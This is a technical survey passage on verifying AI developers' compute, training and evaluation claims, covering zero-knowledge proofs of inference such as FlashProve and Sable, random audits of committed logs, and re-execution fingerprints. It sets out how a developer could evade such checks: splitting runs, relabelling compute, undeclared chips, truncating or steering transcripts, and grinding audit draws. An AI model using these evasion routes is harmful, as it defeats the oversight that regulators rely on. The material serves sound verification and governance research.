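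These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run, which for 10^26 operations would be about 900,000 chip-hours. Choi and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 and on models of up to a billion weights, and the effect was clearer in the larger models. The checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning, but they have no mathematical guarantee. The checker needs access to the data and the weights, and is almost certain to miss changes to only a few examples. The method could therefore support a claim about the amount or general kind of training data much better than a claim that the data contained no instructions for making a weapon.

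A genuine transcript of C also provides no information about D. To find D, the checker needs hardware evidence of a run for which the developer has no transcript.

### How feasible the surveys thought this was

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of methods for feasibility and estimated how long each would take to develop:

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
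| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use and similar readings with approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |

The easiest methods depend mainly on paperwork, inspections and cabling. The ones that would show what a chip really computed take longer.

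*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. One verification scheme would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that all parties had checked. The survey deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

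The agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher worked on both. Both surveys also consider governments that try to deceive each other, a harder problem than a regulator faces with a domestic company. The regulator can demand invoices, send inspectors and question staff, and Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

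Progress since then has been small. Besides the power experiments and the design for a network tap, Cankaya mentions early tests of memory wiping and an AI "inspector" that distinguished training from inference using readings such as power and temperature. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at the May 2026 workshop still described evidence of training compute as a direction for future research, including zero-knowledge proofs of how much compute a run had used. None of these sources reports a test of a complete system on a frontier training run.

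### Runs that escape the count

A developer could split a long run into several short ones, each below the threshold and each starting from the previous run's final weights. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a checker can reproduce. But fine-tuning legitimately starts from an existing model, so a rule for safety records should instead apply to the total compute along the chain of hashes linking each model to the next. A developer could also split a run between sites. Two clusters of 5,000 chips, each too small to attract attention, could together do 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year if they could share one run efficiently.

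Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model attempts many tasks, and training then strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so a developer could label it as serving customers. If it takes up 80% of the compute in a run of 10^26 operations, and a rule counts only the remaining 20%, the run appears as 2 × 10^25 operations.

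This also weakens limits on data flow, one of the highest-rated methods in the table. These limits would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips that can exchange text with the outside but not the much larger volumes of data that conventional training requires. Such groups could still produce attempts for a reinforcement-learning run elsewhere, because the attempts are text. The developer also cannot commit to the training data for such a run in advance, as Shavit acknowledges, because the model creates the data during the run. Cankaya expects totals of training compute to be too coarse to expose covert development, and wants evidence about each piece of work.

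Every design depends on knowing which chips exist. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from the scope of their tap. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is plausible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable ones. For a single developer, a regulator could compare the chipmakers' sales records and the cloud companies' customer lists with the developer's own inventory. If the developer rented 10,000 chips abroad through a subsidiary and trained D on them, the logs, taps and meters on its other 100,000 chips would all give correct readings without revealing the run. An invoice, or an engineer who had worked on D, would be more likely to reveal it.

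## Zero-knowledge proofs

Chip signatures, power-meter readings and hashes from network taps are good evidence only if nobody has tampered with the devices, and the developer may own the building that houses them. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that the developer can compute on any machine, because nobody can feasibly produce a valid file for a false statement. If the developer could prove in this way that C solved 31 of the 200 exercises in E, the checker would not need to care who owned the chips. The main obstacle is computing time. Hardware attestation may slow a model by only a few per cent, whereas most published proofs for large language models take at least dozens of times as long as running the model.

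### Turning a layer into equations

A language model produces its answer through a very long calculation, mostly by multiplying tables of numbers (matrices). To prove that this calculation was done correctly, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. Many systems build a Merkle tree over a copy of the weights, encoded so that changing one weight changes most of the copy. The developer can then answer narrow questions about the weights, and the checker can verify each answer from a small number of leaves. The ordinary weight hash doesn't allow this, because a checker can only compare it with the hash of the whole file.

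The developer next writes each layer as equations between whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the two main methods for proving that these equations hold: the sumcheck protocol for matrix multiplication and table lookups for the other operations.

Take a tiny layer with weights W, input X and output Y:

```
     W           X             Y
   1   2       5   6       19   22
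   3   4       7   8       43   50
```

Each number in Y combines a row of W with a column of X, so 43 is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7. A checker who has Y but not W can test the whole table like this:

1. The checker draws two random numbers, say 3 for the rows and 2 for the columns. It multiplies the first row of Y by 1 − 3 = −2 and the second by 3, and adds them to get (91, 106). It multiplies these by 1 − 2 = −1 and 2, and adds them to get 121.
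2. The developer combines the rows of W in the same way, which gives (7, 8), and the columns of X, which gives (7, 9). If Y is correct, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must also be 121, and it is.
3. The developer sends the formula g(t) = 49 + 21t + 2t², which is (7 + t)(7 + 2t) multiplied out. At t = 0 it gives the first product, 49, and at t = 1 the second, 72. The checker confirms that these add up to 121.
4. The checker draws a random t, say 5, and finds that g(5) is 204. The developer states that the two factors are 12 and 17, and the checker confirms that 12 × 17 is 204.
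5. The 12 is a mixture of the four weights, which the checker verifies against the commitment. The 17 is a mixture of the numbers in X. Since the previous layer produced X, the checker verifies the 17 by repeating the procedure there.

If the developer had reported 44 instead of 43, Step 1 would give 118. The developer would then need a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 118, such as 49 + 18t + 2t². At t = 5 this formula gives 189, but the factors still multiply to 204, so the check would fail. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two points, and real systems draw t from so many numbers that the checker will almost never pick a point where they agree.

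If the rows of W had 4,096 numbers instead of two, the developer and the checker would need 12 rounds of this exchange, because each round halves the number of terms. The developer can also produce the whole exchange alone and save it as a file. It gets the random numbers by hashing all its messages so far, which stops it from choosing convenient ones. The file starts from the model's answer and goes back through the model to the prompt, which the checker already knows.

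A layer also includes operations other than multiplication. Suppose the next step divides each output by ten and rounds it, so that 43 becomes 4. A public table lists the correct result for every possible input, and the developer proves that each of its input-output pairs, such as (43, 4), appears there. If the developer claims that 43 becomes 5, the proof fails because (43, 5) is not in the table.

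These steps alone would not keep the weights secret. The 12 in the example reveals something about W, and four such numbers from different draws would usually be enough to work out all four weights. A zero-knowledge system therefore hides such numbers using random values.

Proof systems also do their arithmetic modulo a prime number, so large numbers wrap around. With the prime 101, for example, 121 and 20 count as the same number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion, because small numbers are fast to process. The design then has to guarantee that no value in the model grows large enough to wrap, or the developer could change the calculation and still pass the check.

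### Why proving costs so much more than computing

In the example, the developer needed only eight multiplications to produce Y, but many more operations to prove it. Xia and colleagues give four reasons why the gap is wide for real models. AI chips get their speed from low-precision arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. It must encode and hash all of this data, and it has to keep moving the data in and out of the GPU's memory, which is often too small to hold it all.

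For one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values (nearly 20 per weight) and 700 billion table lookups. Hardware that speeds up only one operation has limited benefit, because Xia and colleagues found that the most computationally demanding step differed between the six proof systems they measured and changed with the length of the text.

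The systems have nevertheless become much faster since 2024:

| System | Model | Text length (tokens) | Tokens per second | Proof size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | — | 2.9 | — | CPU server |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | 0.02 | — | — |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | — | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB | One H100 GPU |
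| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | 110 | 19 MB | One H100 GPU |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 44 | 141 MB | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 41 | — | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | — | 450 seconds per proof | 8.4 MB | One RTX 6000D GPU |

Xia and colleagues collected the figures for zkLLM, DeepProve and Attestable, and warn that the results are not directly comparable because the systems differ in security, rounding and hardware. The figure for Attestable's speed comes from its vendor's blog. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the VerInf figure and that Attestable has not published its code. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, so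 proving its inference takes less computation than its size suggests.

### What a proven score would state

Most of these systems prove that a model gave a certain answer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to turn such proofs into a proof of a test score, in what they describe as the first end-to-end demonstration for arbitrary models. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no conversation with the checker.) The developer runs the test as usual, proves each answer, and publishes three things:

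(Π, H(W), (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|)

The last is the score, here the average difference between the correct answers yᵢ and the model's answers f(xᵢ) over N questions. H(W) is the hash of the weights. Π is a single proof that weights with that hash produced all the answers and that the developer calculated the score correctly.

For checkpoint C, the proof would establish that the developer holds weights matching a specific commitment, and that running those weights on these 200 exercises with these settings produced answers that a specific scoring program counts as 31 successes. The developer can generate the proof after scoring, so it could finish the test on 3 March and generate the proof overnight, before the officer decides on 4 March.

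The developer can also publish the separate proofs for all 200 answers. Others could then recompute the score or look for patterns, but a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. A single proof of the total hides the answers, but it also hides any patterns in them. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where good overall accuracy can conceal much better results for white and male faces. Similarly, a total of 31 could conceal that C had solved all the hardest exercises.

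The proof also doesn't show that the test and scoring program were well chosen, so the developer can produce a valid proof of a score from a faulty scoring program. If another language model grades the answers, the developer has to prove that this model was run correctly as well.

E is a poor fit for zero-knowledge proofs for two reasons. First, the developer cannot prove a calculation on exercises it does not have, so the method fails if the auditor wants to keep the exercises secret from the developer. The auditor could send them to a TEE instead. Second, E requires C to attack another computer, whose replies come from outside the model. The proof would not show that those replies were genuine, so someone else would have to vouch for them.

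South and colleagues tested the method on small models. For one that recognises handwritten digits, all the proofs together took up less than 100 megabytes. Their language model, a copy of GPT-2, needed a separate proof for every token. Newer systems can cover a whole text with one proof.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere. *AViD Workshop 2026* says Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of this kind. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to establish which model produced a reply, in case a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text.

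Infobae lists other uses that Anthropic suggests. Outside evaluators could confirm that the public uses the model they tested, a company could detect a compromised server, and regulators could check that companies serve only approved models.

A developer using FlashProve would first commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, and could then prove individual requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores handles about 110 tokens a second, and that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes. The checker needs no GPU. It downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once, then checks each proof in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

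At 110 tokens a second, a full request takes about nine seconds. But FlashProve handles requests in batches of 24, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. That speed includes every token the model reads, whereas by default the proof covers only the next token. An optional setting covers every token of a reply. Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to the speed. However, the setting accepts tokens that the model did not rank first, so it provides weaker assurance about each one.

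The developer has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests because each proof reveals a few positions in the encoded, masked copy of the weights. Someone who collected enough of these positions could reconstruct the original weights.

Across Anthropic's runs, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needed to read the same prompts on eight H100s. At the heaviest load, it took about 94 times as much. Models read text much faster than they write it, so the multiple would probably be lower for a service that mostly writes long replies. Even so, few companies would multiply their computing bill by 70 to prove every reply. Proving only the few runs that decide whether a model is safe to release would cost much less.

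A zero-knowledge proof is only as trustworthy as the software that checks it. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts true statements, rejects false ones and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two gave the same results on every test. The Lean proofs do not cover the C++ program, and Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. A regulator could use the slow program for the few zero-knowledge proofs that matter most.

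FlashProve is a research prototype. Ticong reports that Anthropic does not maintain the code and has announced no plans to use it in commercial Claude services. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

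FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most dangerous-capability tests. If C writes 20,000 tokens while trying to break into a machine, 1,024 tokens would cover about a twentieth of the attempt.

### Proving a slightly different model

Language models normally run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, so the output can change slightly with the order of the additions or the number of requests the chip is handling at once. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct answer, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers. It also assumes deterministic decoding, in which the model always chooses its highest-scoring token, whereas ordinary services often choose at random among several likely ones.

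Anthropic's team compared 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point system with the choices of the whole-number version, and according to Ticong, none matched at every token. These mismatches do not mean that anyone had swapped the model. Solberg reports that FlashProve's first choice differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match in full only about once in 1,100 tries.

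An honest developer therefore cannot prove an ordinary reply under FlashProve's strict rule and must run the whole-number version for the test. Sable has the same requirement, and Solberg measured its effect on model performance. On Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

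A gap of 1.7 points on a test of 200 exercises is three or four exercises. The gap might be larger on tests of long hacking attempts than on school-style questions. The developer can avoid the problem by releasing the version it tested, as with an audit of a rounded copy.

Sable, from the company MoonMath, proves more about a reply than FlashProve does. Its proof covers every token, the rule for when the model stops, and any random choices, which follow from a seed that the developer did not choose. In FlashProve, a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply, so a developer could cut off C's answer just before a successful attack and prove only the part before it. Sable prevents this, and its fixed seed also prevents a developer from repeating an exercise until C happens to fail, although the developer could still reword the prompt.

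Sable handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model. FlashProve's multiple has a different baseline, so the two are not comparable. At Sable's speed for its longest texts, proving the 4 million tokens that C might write during E would take one GPU about 27 hours and cost about $67. This estimate assumes that C has only 32 billion weights and that Sable could handle slightly longer texts, but it suggests that price alone would not stop a developer from proving an important test.

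Secrecy is a bigger problem, because Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A developer who proves each exercise separately would produce that many in 100 runs of E. As built, Sable suits models whose weights are already public and auditors who can handle proofs of 111 to 500 megabytes.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the ordinary floating-point model unchanged. The serving system records the numbers passed between parts of the model, and after the reply, a separate program proves the calculations in a random selection of those parts. Each check starts from the recorded input to one part and allows only for that step's rounding error, so small differences do not build up along the text. In more than three million checks across five models, the method never rejected an honest calculation.

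This flexibility comes with a large tolerance for cheating. At the default settings, a company can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens it generates, and still pass every time. That may be good enough against a company that secretly serves a cheaper model to save money. It would be nearly useless for E, where a developer could turn a successful attack into a failed one by changing a few tokens. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would still let the developer change far too many tokens, and it takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

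Song, an independent researcher, also measured the full procedure on much smaller models than Anthropic did. Generating one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, but verifying it took only about a hundredth of a second. According to Song, the argument that this faster version hides everything it should is still incomplete.

The commitment has to be linked to the weight hash in the safety records, whichever system a developer uses. For a model with public weights, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the files. For a closed model, an auditor with access would have to confirm that the commitment and the hash 7b1e came from the same weights. The developer also has to log the commitment before the test, so that it cannot train a weaker model afterwards and prove that model's score instead.

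### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that, at each step, the developer ran the committed data through the model, calculated the correction to the weights and applied it as declared. The proof could replace a signed statement in the chain of records between the tested model and the released one. If the deployment team added an adapter, a checker could confirm which committed data it was trained on without seeing the data.

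Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proves the training of adapters for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a short training run of 1,000 steps would take two to four minutes to run and 34 to 69 hours to prove. Another system, VFT, has a reported proving time of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and can combine the steps into one certificate for the whole run.

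Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid proving the training steps at all. Their method checks the finished checkpoint:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer proves the committed model's result on those texts.

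The developer cannot train the model on the texts because it commits to the weights before seeing them. The computation the proof requires does not depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it establishes only how the finished model performs. The developer could have produced that model with undeclared data or far more compute than it reported.

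The measured times were 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. These times cover the model's main operations, tested separately, not a complete proof. The method is much better suited to a measure that the model can produce by reading a text once, such as the probability it assigns to a dangerous answer, than to a long attempt to break into a computer.

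Gong, Liu and Li found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) that a valid proof of a model's answer does not show how much computation the company did to produce it. None of these proofs can therefore replace an account of chip-hours.

One proposal for frontier training aims to bring the overhead of a proof below 10% in a future system, on the grounds that no developer would pay to double the price of such a run. The measured overhead of proving fine-tuning steps is about 1,000 times the plain computation, or roughly 10,000 times the target. At that rate, proving the 29-day run on 100,000 chips would keep the same chips busy for 79 years.

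## Random audits of committed records

Proving a training step takes about a thousand times as much computation as running it, so nobody will prove every step, and no auditor can read every record in a busy log. A random sample of a few hundred records can still expose widespread falsification if the developer commits to all its records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will open.

### Commit first, draw afterwards

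Take a log of 10,000 records, about a week's worth for a developer that runs 5,000 evaluations a week. The audit has four steps:

1. The developer adds all 10,000 records to the log, and the log witnesses countersign the root.
2. Only then does someone draw random numbers between 1 and 10,000.
3. The developer opens exactly the records with those numbers, each with its salt and an inclusion proof.
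4. The checker examines them and counts any record that the developer cannot produce as false.

Without the last rule, the developer could claim to have lost whichever records would expose it. The random draw cannot select a run that the developer never logged.

Suppose 100 of the records are false. If the developer learns before step 1 which records will be audited, it can write those honestly and falsify others. If it can influence the draw after step 1, it can keep the 100 false records from being selected. In both cases, the audit finds no false records.

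Checks within a single computation must also be hidden from the party being checked. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a customer hides three test tokens in an encrypted prompt and compares the model's scores at those positions with known values. A provider that could see the test tokens would run the right model only on those three. Because the prompt is encrypted, the provider has to guess where they are, and with a 100-token prompt its chance of guessing all three positions is about 1 in 177,000.

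Skipping step 2 and choosing the records by hashing the root would let a developer avoid detection. If 100 records are false, there is about a 5% chance that 300 draws will miss them all. The developer could change one salt, recompute the root, and repeat until the root selects no false records. That would take about 20 attempts and a fraction of a second. Zero-knowledge systems get their random numbers in a similar way, but this is safe because a false proof has almost no chance of passing.

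Public randomness prevents this. The audit rules might specify the first value that NIST's Randomness Beacon publishes after noon on the day after the witnesses sign. Anyone can then hash that value with 1, 2, 3 and so on to get the record numbers and confirm that the auditor opened the right records.

A joint draw avoids relying on the beacon's operator. The developer and the auditor each choose a random number, publish its hash, and reveal the number once both hashes are public. They then combine the two numbers, and the result is unpredictable if either party chose at random. The party that reveals second can work out the result beforehand and could withhold its number, so the rules should treat a refusal by the developer as a failed audit. Both methods also protect the developer, because the auditor cannot choose which records to inspect.

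### What 300 draws can find

If a share *f* of the records is false, *n* draws find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one false record about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or 0.049. If 0.1% are false, the chance of finding one falls to 26%. If there is a single false record among 10,000, the chance is 3%, and the checker would have to open 9,500 records to reach 95%.

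The number of random draws an audit needs hardly depends on the size of the log. In his working draft on compute verification, Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those GPUs only produced zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen requests, they could prove about 11,000 a day at the speed of zkLLM. If none of a day's proofs failed, an auditor could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of that day's requests, or nearly five million, broke the rules.

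Sampling is therefore good at detecting repeated falsification, such as an evaluation team lowering one score in every hundred, but it is likely to miss a single decisive false record, such as one saying that a model solved 31 tasks when it solved 71.

### Opening every decisive record

The checker can improve its chances by dividing the records into groups and sampling each at a different rate, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The design below still opens 300 records:

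| Group | Records | Opened | Chance of opening a single false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release approvals, with the threshold results and reviews they cite | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Runs without a result, rescored runs, and exploratory runs that used threshold exercises | 240 | 120 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 120 | 1.2% |

The checker will now certainly open the record that decided C's release, but if 1% of the records in the third group are false, its chance of finding at least one of them falls to 70%. Opening 300 records from that group instead of 120 would raise the chance back to 95% and bring the total opened to 480.

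As with Crosby and Wallach's method, the checker has to rely on labels that the developer writes. Cankaya accepts untrusted labels in his design because opening a record shows whether its label was true. An approval also contains the hash of the result it relies on, so the checker can follow that link even if the label is wrong. The design is weakest for runs that no approval cites, such as the one on 1 March in which C solved 70 tasks. If the developer labels that run "server maintenance", it goes into the third group, and the checker will probably never open it. A wrong label should therefore count as a false record.

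A single falsified record in the log may contain many false results. If C reached the threshold of 50 tasks and the developer reported 31, at least 19 of the 200 task results must be false. A checker who opens 30 of the 200 transcripts at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one with a false result. If the developer reported 49, one false result would be enough to hide that C reached the threshold, and the checker would have only a 15% chance of picking its transcript. For reported scores near the threshold, the checker should open every transcript.

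### What to do with an opened record

A computer can check an opened record's signature and inclusion proof in milliseconds, but a false score passes both checks.

Comparing the record with other sources takes longer but catches more. The cluster's job scheduler should show a run of the right length on the right machines, and an outside evaluator may have its own copy of a result. The checker can also rerun the logged grader on the transcripts, which would expose a false score attached to genuine transcripts.

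If the developer forged the transcripts too, the checker has to run the model again. The simplest way is to give C the whole test again. If C really solves about 31 of the 200 tasks, chance alone would typically move its score by about five, so a second score of 71 would be strong evidence against the record. This takes as much computation as the original test, which is reasonable for a release decision. To check a particular transcript, the checker gives the model the recorded prompt and the target system's recorded replies, and sees whether it writes the same text.

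### Why an honest rerun can differ

The floating-point rounding that keeps FlashProve from proving ordinary replies also complicates re-execution, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

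A GPU splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested programs that turn text into lists of numbers and found that changing the batch size changed those numbers by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. When two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a single rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then differs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

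### Methods that tolerate the difference

The checker can feed the finished transcript to the model and see what it would have chosen at each position, instead of having it write the whole text again. Reading is typically three to five times faster than writing, and one early difference no longer invalidates the comparison for the rest of the text.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, a provider using TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, and the checker recomputes them and allows for small deviations. They report that TOPLOC's single tolerance for these deviations is too loose to detect quantisation.

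They also point out that all such fingerprints show only that the model could have read the text, not that it wrote it. A developer could write a clumsy, failed attack itself, run C over it, and submit a perfect fingerprint.

Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so an honest provider has almost no freedom in what the model writes. The checker measures how far each token falls short of the one it would have chosen itself and averages the shortfall over many tokens. As with Sable, somebody other than the developer should choose the seed. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and so has the same limitation as TOPLOC.

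The noise is small compared with most kinds of cheating. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between two sets of model scores. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9, while the smallest change they tested, a single step of further training, produced a difference of 471. They recommend a tolerance of 15 to 20, though they tested only models with up to 8 billion weights.

A developer that wants C to fail needs to change only a few words, whereas substituting a model changes nearly every number. In Token-DiFR's tests, over 98% of tokens matched, so a 20,000-token transcript could contain up to 400 mismatches that would not be suspicious. A developer might use some of them to steer C away from a successful attack, and an average over the whole transcript would probably not reveal this.

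### Methods that remove the difference

Deterministic kernels are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A rerun that uses them on the same hardware and software matches the original exactly, so the checker doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that ordinary software can already reproduce a model's outputs exactly if the developer records the right details. In his tests, two popular inference programs gave identical results whenever the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were the same. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model runs, so the developer only has to log the batch size at each step. The only random behaviour came from one routine for models with rounded weights, in which parallel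 additions finish in an unpredictable order.

He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips. It reproduced every bit of a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights, so a checker might not need the developer's hardware. But he has not optimised it for speed, and a frontier model is far larger.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Cost to the developer |
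|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Misses quantisation, according to Karvonen and colleagues | Roughly 5–20 bytes per token, as for similar fingerprints |
| Token-DiFR | Detects 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999) | None |
| Activation-DiFR | Detects 4-bit quantisation within 2 tokens (AUC above 0.999) | 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints |
| Deterministic kernels | Exact match on the same set-up | About 20% of throughput in one implementation; "minimal", according to DeepSeek |
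| Logging the batch size | Exact match in Cankaya's tests | One number per step |

An AUC of 0.999 means the test ranks a random altered sample as more suspicious than a random honest one 99.9% of the time. Token-DiFR does less well when honest providers use different chips, because the checker must then allow for more variation.

Exact matching is the better choice for safety records because it prevents steering. A developer that does not want to reorganise its commercial service for this could still run its threshold evaluations on one type of machine with a fixed batch size.

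### One path through the computation

Anchuri and colleagues apply the idea of commit-then-sample to a single answer. Their protocol avoids both re-execution and a full proof:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. After the model answers, the developer commits to the trace, which contains every intermediate value in the computation.
3. The checker sends a random number, which selects one value in the output, one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the input.
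4. The developer opens the values on this path, along with all the values and weights that fed into each.
5. The checker recomputes each value on the path and compares it with the committed one.

The path has to reach the input because the input is the only part of the trace the developer can't invent. Checking isolated values would work badly, since related models behave almost identically in their early layers.

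On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on the same computer. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. Newer proof systems are much faster than zkLLM, so the gap has narrowed. The trace was also short, apparently 64 tokens. The trace of a 20,000-token transcript would take up about 31 gigabytes, which the developer would have to store or be able to recompute exactly.

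The protocol's speed depends on an assumption that is less well established than the cryptography behind zero-knowledge proofs. It relies on the observation that models with different outputs also differ internally along almost any path. Experiments support this, and none of about 3.5 million path checks accepted a trace that the researchers had forged for Llama-2-7B. But there is no mathematical proof of it, and the formal guarantee covers only a developer that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace.

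A developer that can invent any trace may need to falsify only one value. If that value is in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change. A 95% chance of detection would require at least 12,000 paths, or about 42 gigabytes of openings if none overlapped. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem. The protocol is therefore better suited to showing that customers receive the model that passed the tests than to showing that C truly failed an exercise.

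The checker also has to take part in real time, because if the developer derived the path from its own commitment, it could keep adjusting the trace until the path avoided the false part, as with the salts.

Anchuri and colleagues describe a second protocol for when two parties, such as a developer and an auditor, have run the same computation and disagree. The parties compare their commitments to the computation's state at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a computation of a million steps, about 20 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step, which a judge can recompute. This identifies the honest party if at least one is honest.

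### When an honest record fails

The detection formula also gives the chance that an audit will wrongly flag an honest developer. If a re-execution test wrongly flags 1% of honest records, an audit of 300 records has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. If the test wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%. A checker using a tolerant method should therefore retest any flagged record on a longer stretch of text before drawing conclusions.

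Cankaya warns that audits no longer deter cheating if developers can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and that the arrangement will soon collapse if checkers treat every bug as fraud. In his design, a record that is missing or does not match its hash is an outright failure. A rerun that gives a different result leads to an investigation, because the cause could be false information about the set-up, a technical fault or a false claim. The two sides need to agree on the stages of that investigation before the first audit.

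### Staff, computing time and secrets

If an auditor spends four hours on each record in the first group, one hour on each in the second and half an hour on each in the third, the 300-record design takes 420 hours and costs $84,000 at $200 an hour. Over a quarter, the log would grow to 130,000 records, but the auditor could still draw the same number from the third group. The cost would depend mostly on how many models the developer releases.

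Computing is a smaller expense. Suppose 150 of the opened records are test results and the auditor checks 30 transcripts from each, or 4,500 of the week's million transcripts. Rerunning them would take 0.45% of the computing used for the evaluations, and having the model only read them would take between 0.09% and 0.15%. Sampling also makes mathematical proofs feasible. At 20,000 tokens each, the 4,500 transcripts contain 90 million tokens. For a model with 32 billion weights, the Sable proof system could cover them in about 25 days on one GPU.

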